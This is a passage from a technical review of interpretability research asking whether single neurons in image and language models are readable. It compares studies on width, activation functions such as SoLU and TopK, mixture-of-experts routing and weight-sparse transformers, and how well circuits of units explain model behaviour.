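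Relatively wide layers also had higher scores, as we would expect if features share units because there are too few units. The trend was strong for convolutional and linear layers and weaker for batch normalisation, but it is based on only five groups of layers. Depth may also explain part of it, since convolutional networks usually get wider towards the end. The SemanticLens paper found more polysemantic units in the narrow ResNet18 than in larger ResNets, but the larger ones are deeper as well as wider. The larger ResNets also had more units that duplicated each other, so not all the extra units represent new features.

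The clearest evidence about width still comes from small networks like those of Jermyn and colleagues, who could widen a layer without changing anything else.

Much of the early evidence on depth in language models came from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features from small groups of MLP units in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, compound terms such as "social security" were spread over several polysemantic units. In middle layers, some features of the wider context, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated unit. Larger models used fewer units per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated unit, some split into finer features, and others didn't change.

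This result about scale is more optimistic than the one for image models, but the two are hard to compare. Gurnee and colleagues chose features and looked for units that carried them, while researchers in the image studies chose units and tested whether people could tell what those units responded to. If a larger model gained some dedicated units along with many more unreadable ones, it could do better on the first test and no better on the second.

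In later work on Llama, Arora and colleagues also found useful units outside the middle layers. They studied sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". At the word "secretaries", the important units were mostly in middle layers and encoded whether the noun was plural. Just before the verb, the important units were mostly in the last few layers and encoded which form of the verb should come next.

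### Training data and training methods

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers with different training objectives. Two had learned to classify labelled images, and the other four were foundation models. Of these four, CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer and showed people where one of the autoencoder's features was active in example images. People then clicked where they expected the same feature to be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the larger labelled-image model scored 86, and the four foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80.

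These scores are for autoencoder features, which combine many units, so they don't show that the foundation models' units are harder to interpret. The comparison may also favour models trained on labels, because Colin and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet and picked the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet classes. A broader model may represent other features more clearly.

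Models whose features were active in small areas of the image scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. That makes sense for a task in which people have to point at something, but six models are very few for a correlation, particularly as their data and objectives varied together. In the earlier human study, however, neither how concentrated a unit's activity was within an image nor how rarely the unit was active reliably predicted whether people could interpret it.

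Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, offers a cleaner comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. People shown generated images understood the adversarially trained network's units significantly better than the ordinary network's. But photographs were far more helpful than generated images for both networks, and with photographs the differences between models were mostly too small to be significant. Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the generated images more than the units. This is plausible because the image-generation method works by changing pixels, and an ordinary network can respond strongly to pixel patterns that look like noise to a person.

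Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too much on any one unit. SemanticLens trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, with different amounts of dropout, eight times at each setting, and changed only the training method. More dropout produced clearer but more redundant units. We would expect the redundancy, since copies of a unit protect the network when one of them is switched off. However, dropout had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so the result doesn't apply to convolutional networks in general.

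Across the 835 models, linear layers had the highest scores, followed by convolutions, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. This ranking is limited evidence about the effect of normalisation because it compares units in normalisation layers with units in other layers, not networks with and without normalisation. It also partly compares architectures, since layer normalisation is typical of transformers and batch normalisation is typical of convolutional networks.

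Comparing convolutional networks with transformers doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference either. The SemanticLens paper finds clearer units in ResNets than in vision transformers and attributes this to ReLU, which many transformers don't use. ReLU may be part of the reason, but the networks also differ in how they move information across the image, how they normalise it and how they were trained.

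### Combinations of units

Even where single units are interpretable, combinations of units may be more interpretable. Klindt and colleagues examined an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small colour photographs. They clustered the layer's responses to images and used each cluster's centre as a direction in the layer's activity. The images that activated these directions most strongly looked more alike than those that most strongly activated single units.

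They also tried adding the activity of two units at a time. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of the two units, but a fair number were more so. Adding a second unit helped least when the first was already among the most interpretable. We would expect this if some features are aligned with single units and others are spread over a few units.

The same kind of directions were also more interpretable than single neurons in recordings from macaque visual cortex. However, Klindt and colleagues found that directions were more interpretable than units even in untrained networks. Clustering selects groups of similar responses, so it may find directions with similar top images in almost any layer. The gap in trained networks is therefore weak evidence that training put features in those directions.

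Sparse autoencoders also look for combinations of units. In an early test on image models, Zimmermann and colleagues compared two kinds of autoencoder with a model's original units and found no systematic difference in interpretability. Researchers who study language models had mostly assumed that autoencoder features were the better choice, and Arora and colleagues set out to check this.

### Circuits made of units in Llama

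A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Earlier work found that circuits made of autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits made of units. But Arora and colleagues point out that the "units" in those comparisons were usually the outputs of MLP layers, which are added to the residual stream. They instead tried the activations in the middle of the layer, where the activation function makes the axes special.

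Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and has to continue with "like" instead of "likes". The sentences come in pairs that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. The test covered four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

To test a circuit, they fixed every candidate outside it at its average activation and measured D, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. They then calculated

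faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with nothing) / (D with the full model − D with nothing)

"With nothing" means every candidate is fixed at its average. If D is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else unchanged. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should then lose its preference for the correct verb.

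With the standard method for choosing units, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

Part of this remaining gap came from the way the method ranked units. For a pair of sentences, a unit's importance is estimated as

change in the unit's activation between the two sentences × effect of a small change in the unit on D

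The second factor is a slope, which can be misleading when measured at a single point because the network is nonlinear. The standard method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the slope over several points between the two sentences. The researchers used ten points, but the estimates can still be noisy in a deep network.

They replaced it with RelP, a method they developed at the same time as another group. For each sentence, RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, so the slope no longer depends on how far the unit moves. For example, Llama's activation function multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and RelP treats that number as a constant.

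Gated units need a further correction because they multiply two quantities. If a unit computes 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its own slope gives 6, and the two results add up to 12, twice the unit's output. RelP therefore halves the slopes. These simplifications affect only the ranking of the units, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and holding those units fixed nearly removed the preference for the correct verb. This circuit was about as compact as the circuits made of autoencoder features. Activations also did better than outputs when the researchers looked for circuits without paired sentences, and in two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

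This is good evidence that the unit axes of an MLP layer matter to what a language model computes. But the comparison with MLP outputs changes the number of candidates as well as the axes. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations but only 4,096 outputs, so part of the advantage could come from having more candidates to choose from. Randomly rotating the activations would keep their number the same and test the axes alone.

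The 200 units in the circuit are a tiny fraction of the candidates. The model has about 459,000 MLP units, and the method counts the same unit at two positions in a sentence as two candidates. But the attention layers kept working normally during the test, so these units are not the whole mechanism. D is also a difference between two forms of the same verb, so anything that raises both forms equally cancels out. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "like" and "likes", but not how it predicts that a verb should come next.

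### Compact circuits and readable units

A small circuit may still be hard to understand. Suppose a unit fires for plural nouns, chemical formulas and the names of football clubs. If the test sentences contain only the first of these, the unit can be part of a small, faithful circuit for grammatical agreement even though it is polysemantic.

Arora and colleagues looked up automatically written descriptions for the units in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", and inspected some of the most important units by hand. Each unit has two descriptions, one for large positive activations and one for large negative ones. For four units, the table compares a shortened version of one description with what the researchers found for activations of the same sign.

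| Unit | Automatic description | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, unit 4140 (positive) | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, unit 12056 (negative) | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, unit 13476 (positive) | Names of scholars | The end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" |
| Layer 30, unit 11158 (positive) | "It" and "may" | The English pronoun "it" |

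The third unit's description mentions only the scholars' names, but the unit probably matters for agreement because two names joined by "and" take a plural verb. Many other units in the circuit have descriptions with no obvious connection to singular and plural. Some of these units may be polysemantic, and others may be badly described. The descriptions were also written for the Instruct version of the model, while the circuit came from the base version, so some units may have changed between the two.

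In the capitals task, the researchers had to select units by hand to get a readable circuit. For the question about Dallas, 257 units had high importance scores. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then changed each group's activations. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

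These interventions show that some small groups of units carry recognisable steps of the model's reasoning, but not that the other 234 units have equally clear roles. The researchers had also removed 12 units that were active on nearly everything, because they thought these units revealed little about a particular task.

They also found readable units in a test with 10,000 addition problems. For each possible last digit, they found a unit whose importance score separated sums ending in that digit from other sums very well. Another unit tracked whether the answer was odd or even. As with the Texas circuit, the researchers searched for units that matched what they already had in mind.

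The connections between units are harder to interpret than the units themselves. The researchers started with the 1,000 units most important for agreement and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping similar units and improving the automatic descriptions.

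The autoencoder circuits were no more compact than those built from units, so researchers who want a small circuit may not need to train an autoencoder first. The comparison only counts components, and does not measure which kind of circuit people find easier to explain. Units also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder only approximates a layer's activity and leaves some of it unexplained.

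Arora and colleagues suggest that units may be more useful in newer architectures because gated MLP layers might let a model represent more features while keeping its activity sparse. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that single units in GPT-2 XL played the roles that their descriptions gave them. This contrast with Llama may not be due to the activation function, because the models also differ in size and training data, and the two groups chose and tested their units differently. To find out whether the activation function is responsible, researchers would have to change it while keeping the rest of the model the same.

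## Changing the activation function and limiting how many units fire

In *Softmax Linear Units*, the 2022 paper that describes the base64 unit, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained pairs of language models that differed almost only in their activation function. They wanted a function that would push features onto single units without making the model worse.

### Softmax linear units

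GELU is close to x times the logistic sigmoid of 1.7x, so each unit's activation depends only on its own total. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which turns all the totals in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1. They called the result SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

A unit with a large total takes most of the shares and leaves little for the others.

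| Totals of four units | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, so they could represent the same feature at the same strength, the first on one unit and the second spread evenly over four. SoLU reduces the first vector's length to 3.79 and the second's to 1. This pushes training toward putting a feature on a single unit.

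Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. We would expect such a loss if ordinary models benefit from putting several features on each unit. Elhage and colleagues found that adding layer normalisation right after SoLU removed this loss. With this step, models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

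But this rescaling undoes part of what SoLU does. If a spread-out feature is the only one present, SoLU shrinks it and the normalisation enlarges it again. The normalisation also cancels the division in the SoLU formula, because that division scales every unit in the layer by the same amount. The rest of the network would receive the same numbers if each unit computed x · exp(x) on its own. That function still favours large totals, since it grows much faster than x.

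To test whether SoLU made units easier to interpret, the team trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model in each of five sizes and drew 60 units at random from each. Team members judged the units without knowing which model they came from, spending one to two minutes per unit on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a unit as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

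| Size | Interpretable units, ordinary model | Interpretable units, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap at 64 layers is about five units out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in larger models may represent subtler ideas that take more than two minutes to recognise, but they didn't test this. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable units was about halfway between the other two, so some of the gain may come from the normalisation.

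The judges saw activations from before the normalisation step. One author also compared activations before and after this step for a unit that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this pattern. After normalisation, far more of the weakly activating passages did not fit. His sorting was not blind, so the evidence is informal, but it suggests that other features pass through SoLU as small activations, which normalisation then enlarges again. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could miss these features completely and still think they understood the layer.

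The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A unit's strongest examples show only whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and further experiments made the team doubt that this predicts its behavior the rest of the time. They had particular doubts about designs that, like SoLU, push large activations to be monosemantic. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence about how units behave when they fire strongly, but not about their behavior overall.

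SoLU helped the team explore layers where they had made little progress before. In early layers, for example, they found separate units for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In late layers, they found units that help write out a word one token at a time, such as one that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

### Activation functions compared on chess

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared activation functions in small language models trained on written records of chess games. Chess is convenient because the board provides a list of candidate features, such as which piece is on a given square. For each feature, they found the unit in one MLP layer that predicted it best, then averaged the F1 scores of these units to get a coverage score.

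| Activation function | Loss on new games | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| GEGLU (gated GELU) | 0.209 | 0.255 |

SoLU did worse than plain GELU here. This doesn't contradict the blinded test, because a unit's top examples can share a clear theme even when the unit is a poor predictor of every board property. The coverage score also counts only the best unit for each property, so it is a poor measure of a typical unit.

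The gated function's low score is fairly weak evidence against Arora and colleagues' suggestion that gating may have made Llama's units more useful, because chess records are not much like ordinary text. A gated unit can also signal something with a large negative activation, which a test for high activations alone would miss.

Yang and colleagues found that width mattered more than the choice among these functions. A model with 8,192 units per MLP layer reached a coverage of 0.53, while one with 2,048 units per layer and a similar total number of parameters reached 0.45 even with a sparse autoencoder. Allowing only the most active units to fire usually raised coverage too, particularly in larger models, but the strictest limits did not always give the highest coverage.

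### From one active unit to eight

SoLU only discourages many units from firing together. A stricter approach is to keep the largest activations and set the rest to zero. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built the most extreme version, in which only one unit could fire at a time. They had expected such models to predict text badly but to have interpretable units, which would have made them valuable for research even if they had no other use.

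Because many units were still polysemantic, the team concluded that designing models without such units was fundamentally "non-viable", and turned to sparse autoencoders.

However, the failure with one active unit doesn't show that a limit of eight would fail, because an input can have several properties at once. For example, a comma can be part of a list in a French legal contract. If only one unit can fire, the network has to ignore some of these properties or use units for combinations of them. With a limit of eight, each property can have its own unit.

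Other researchers have since trained models with looser limits. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models that perform well with such a limit in all but the last two layers. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested directly whether a limit makes units easier to interpret. Each MLP layer in their model computes

W₂ · TopK(ReLU(W₁h))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Unlike SoLU with normalisation, this leaves no small activations for a later step to enlarge.

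The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions with different widths and values of K, including dense versions with no limit on how many units can fire. During training, they regularly reset units that almost never fired. The version they studied most closely has 8,192 units in each MLP layer, and only eight per layer can fire on any token.

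To score a unit, they had a language model describe it from the examples that activated it most strongly. The language model was then tested on identifying, from the description alone, which 10 of 20 new examples activated the unit. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The table shows the average scores for 100 randomly chosen units from each model.

| Model | Units per layer | Description score | 95% interval |
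|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight units active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

Comparison with the dense model of equal width shows that most of the gain came from limiting how many units fire, not from having more units. This is much stronger evidence than the SoLU test, because the new examples included weaker activations and text on which the unit did not fire. But the researchers drew active examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the unit, so weak activations still counted for less.

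They also published examples at several levels of activation for 20 random units, and concluded that each unit responds to a specific concept. One fires on the lesson at the end of a story, and another on loud noises. The examples at lower activation are sometimes less convincing. One unit fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object appears, as in "something beautiful – a rainbow", but at about a tenth of its maximum it also fires on "it" in a sentence about a girl who didn't like a flickering light.

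### What the limit costs

The sparse model needed eight times as many units as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of MLP units divided by the residual stream width of 256. Doubling the number of units lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving K, the number that can fire, raises it by about 1%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as many units to keep the loss the same.

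This is a fairly small sacrifice, but the formula comes from one data set and one small design, so it may not hold for larger models. In a very wide layer with 16,384 units and only eight active at a time, nearly 23% of units almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model. The network also has to compute every unit's total to find the eight largest, so extra width adds computation even though few units fire.

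### Small circuits and a compressed copy

Korznikov and colleagues looked for small groups of units that could account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When they set all but 11 MLP units to zero, "eat" kept about 96% of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to particular words, others to a character's hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat". Setting the hunger unit to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

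They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 units or fewer preserved at least 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. The exception was "paper", after a sentence about wrapping a gift. For "mirror", three units were enough, but removing them left about 90% of the probability intact, so other units could do the same job.

These circuits are much smaller than the 200-unit circuit for subject–verb agreement in Llama, but the sizes aren't comparable. Each of these circuits explains one prediction in a small model, and the researchers tested it on the same prompt they used to choose its units. The Llama circuit had to work on new sentences.

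Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to watch polysemantic units appear. They trained a dense layer with only 1,024 units to reproduce the outputs of one of the sparse model's layers. The dense layer's error was about 8% of the variation in those outputs. They then measured each dense unit's average activity when a given sparse unit fired.

About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of the activity linked to each sparse unit, and each dense unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse units. The main sources of one dense unit were four sparse units that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote completely different words. A dense unit's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse sources' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled sources.

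This demonstration is more realistic than the toy models because the features came from training on text. But 1,024 dense units can't match 8,192 sparse units one to one, so some sharing was inevitable. The figure of 150 may also be too high. Up to eight sparse units fire together, and the averaging counts a dense unit's activity toward all of them, even if it responds to only one. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that sparse units that often fire together were linked to similar sets of dense units. The experiment shows what happens when a network compresses a sparse layer, but not that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse ones.

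Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer to check how well other tools recover a model's real units. They gave a sparse autoencoder the right number of features and of active features. Its closest features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the units' true output directions. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder recovered the units poorly even though the layer fit its assumptions well, which is one more reason to want models whose own units are readable.

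### Sparsely gated linear units

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, found a less compute-intensive way to choose a few units from a very wide layer. A separate gating network scores the units, and only the eight with the highest scores contribute. The full layer runs several such selections in parallel. Each selected unit takes a weighted sum of its input and multiplies the sum by its score, with no activation function.

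To choose among a million units, the gating network computes two lists of 1,000 scores each. Every unit corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, so the network can find the best units from 2,000 scores instead of a million.

Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a large general text dataset, using the same amount of computation for each type of model. The new layers predicted text as well as or better than dense layers and other sparse designs. Adding an activation function to the new layers made their predictions worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, where lower is better) rose from 18.2 to 21.1 with ReLU and to 20.6 with Swish. Choosing which units to use apparently gives the network enough nonlinearity without an activation function.

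These results suggest that a strict limit on active units need not hurt performance. However, a model with this limit can take longer to train than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation, because current chips are built for dense layers.

Schug studied the interpretability of groups of units in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The model used similar groups for different names, and the groups that fired on "dog" resembled those for other animals. But the groups most similar to those for "wore" had no obvious connection to the word. Schug also ran the model on sentences such as "The turtle was" while forcing it to use the groups it would normally use for a different noun. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other noun's usual adjective, so the groups affect what the model predicts. Schug didn't test whether any single unit has a clear meaning.

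### Mixture-of-experts models

To save computation, many large language models already limit how many of their units can fire. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Yang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which every unit outside the chosen experts has an activation of zero.

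*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that units in toy models became more monosemantic as the share of active experts fell. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code, it collected equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. It measured how well a simple classifier could detect the concept from a single unit, and kept the best result from any layer or expert.

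Single units in mixture-of-experts models detected concepts much better than single units in dense models, often almost perfectly. The gap shrank when the classifier could use more units, and it was larger for models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the result, since a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters beat a related dense model with 7 billion.

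The test favours mixtures in two ways, though. First, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already removed many of the tokens that could wrongly activate a unit. A unit could also get a perfect score for detecting a concept within one expert, even if most examples of the concept went to other experts. Second, they kept the best result from every expert, which gave mixtures more chances of including a high-scoring unit. The study is decent evidence that mixtures contain some very selective units, but it doesn't show that their typical unit is monosemantic.

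Yang and colleagues avoided the first problem by counting a unit as inactive whenever the router didn't choose its expert. In their chess models, a standard mixture had coverage of 0.424, compared with 0.356 for the dense GELU model with the same number of active parameters. But the mixture had 16,384 units per layer and the dense model had 4,096, so the mixture's greater width may explain its higher coverage.

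They also built their own version, with ReLU experts and a router that tends to select experts in which few units would fire. Switching the experts of a standard mixture from GELU to ReLU cut the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166, but coverage barely changed. A second score, which measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the units, rose from 0.734 to 0.829.

On ordinary text, descriptions of units in the smaller version of the model were about as accurate as descriptions of autoencoder features from GPT-2, and descriptions of units in the larger version were more accurate. The test used examples from each tenth of a unit's activation range, which makes it more informative than a test using only the examples that activate the unit most strongly.

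*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a general advantage for mixtures. They studied the 768 numbers, or coordinates, that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and scored how well a description of a coordinate fits new passages. A score of 0 means the description fits no better than one borrowed from another coordinate, and 1 means it fits perfectly.

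| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Mixture with separate outputs | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture predicted text best but had the least readable outputs. This may be consistent with Herbst and colleagues' findings, because they examined units inside the experts, not the experts' combined output. In a standard mixture, every chosen expert adds to all 768 output coordinates, so even interpretable units would be mixed together in the output. Mankash and colleagues therefore designed a version in which each of 768 experts writes to only one coordinate, and the router chooses 38 experts per token. Its coordinates were easier to describe than those of the dense model, and slightly easier than the features (which scored 0.489) of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. But the score uses only passages that strongly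 activate a coordinate, so it has the same weakness as the SoLU test.

Herbst and colleagues also interpreted whole experts, and found that short descriptions fit most of them well. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that the boundaries between experts were less clear. In six models, they picked the 6.25% of units that contributed most to the output on each kind of text, such as mathematics or medicine.

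Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these units, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. The units for one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held units for other kinds, so an expert's overall preferences can hide differences between its units. However, Zhou and colleagues measured how much units contribute, and a unit that matters mainly for medical text could still respond to several unrelated medical ideas.

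### Whether the 2023 verdict still holds

None of the later models is a counterexample to Bricken and colleagues' narrowest claim, that changing the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model. Even for the Sparse Transformer, descriptions of units were wrong about 13% of the time, and some units activate weakly on inputs that don't fit their descriptions.

Their broader verdict on the approach now looks too pessimistic, because a design can be useful without removing every polysemantic unit. The Sparse Transformer achieves the kind of improvement they had originally hoped for, with units that are far easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss.

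The improvement may not hold in a large model trained on general text. Children's stories have simple plots and a small vocabulary, so 8,192 units per layer may be enough for most of the features that matter. General text includes chemistry, law, computer code and many languages, so it may have far more useful features than a layer has units. SoLU's weak result at 64 layers is another reason not to assume that gains in small models will carry over.

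Schug's larger models would be good for testing this because they perform well on general text with very few active units. Researchers could describe randomly chosen units from these models and from dense models trained with the same amount of computation, then test the descriptions on both weak and strong activations.

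## Training networks with very few connections

Weight sparsity is a constraint that sets most of a network's weights to exactly zero. It differs from limiting how many units fire, which leaves each unit with all its connections. In an ordinary transformer with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, every MLP unit has 2,048 incoming weights and 2,048 outgoing ones, and hardly any are zero. Even if a unit fires for only one thing, it is hard to tell from so many weights how it does this.

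Having many weights is also a problem because some of them mean nothing. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls these "interference weights" and explains that they arise because many features have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. Two features that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them, which wrongly suggests that the weight plays a role in the computation. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's research on weight sparsity, says in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage of weight sparsity is being certain that such weights are absent.

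### Why few connections favour single units

A later unit that needs only the cat feature can read it from the clean code for cats and cars with weights (1, 0), but needs weights (0.71, 0.71) to read it from the mixed code. A limit on connections therefore favours the clean code, which takes one connection instead of two, while a penalty on large weights does not.

The difference in the number of connections grows as a layer spreads a feature over more units. Suppose a feature depends on three coordinates of the stream, and the layer writes the result to two others. A single unit can do this with five connections. If the layer uses four units, and each reads all three coordinates and writes to both of the others, it needs 20.

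The axes that require the fewest connections depend on what later units compute. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars needs two connections to the clean code but only one to the mixed code, with weights (1.41, 0). Limiting the number of connections therefore favours features that later layers use separately, and these may not be the features that a person would name.

The same pressure applies to the residual stream. Rotating the stream of an ordinary transformer makes no difference, but in a weight-sparse model it would make many of the zero weights nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stream's kurtosis, the measure that revealed special axes in ordinary transformers, rose as the weights became sparser.

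A unit with only four inputs can still respond to four unrelated things, so having few connections doesn't guarantee that a unit is monosemantic. But if the limit counts only nonzero weights, a designer can add many more units without adding connections, so more features can have their own units.

This may be why removing weights from ordinary networks hasn't made them more interpretable. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing weights from the image classifier ResNet-50 did not change how many units matched nameable concepts until accuracy began to fall. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.092) between how much of an image network the researchers removed and an automatic interpretability score. In both studies, the pruned networks had no more units than the originals.

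### Sparse models of Python code

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started training with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

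That is a much looser limit on activity than the eight units out of 8,192 that Korznikov and colleagues allowed. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it.

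A node in these circuits is an MLP unit, a coordinate inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node an on–off switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off stay fixed at their average activation. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

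At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely harmed performance on that task.

Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

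Circuit size is only an indirect measure of whether people can interpret units. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as "somewhat interpretable", but unlike the SoLU researchers, they didn't run a blinded comparison with nodes from a dense model. Arora and colleagues also found fairly compact circuits of units in an ordinary language model, so a compact circuit doesn't require sparse weights.

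### How a model closes a string

Python code can put a string in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and nine edges, which works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer reads the token that opens the string. One of its units is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind.
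2. A later attention head has to find this token again. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. This head uses the quote detector as its key and the kind of mark as its value.
3. The head copies the kind of mark to the current token, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

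The connections show why both units are necessary. The first determines where the attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies.

The two MLP units and the head's two channels (one for queries and keys, one for values) have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This circuit uses nine, and the other 32 could serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues looked at activity across all the training data and found that some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly one meaning and others didn't. Their clearest example, which they say they picked by hand, is a coordinate of the attention layer's output that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

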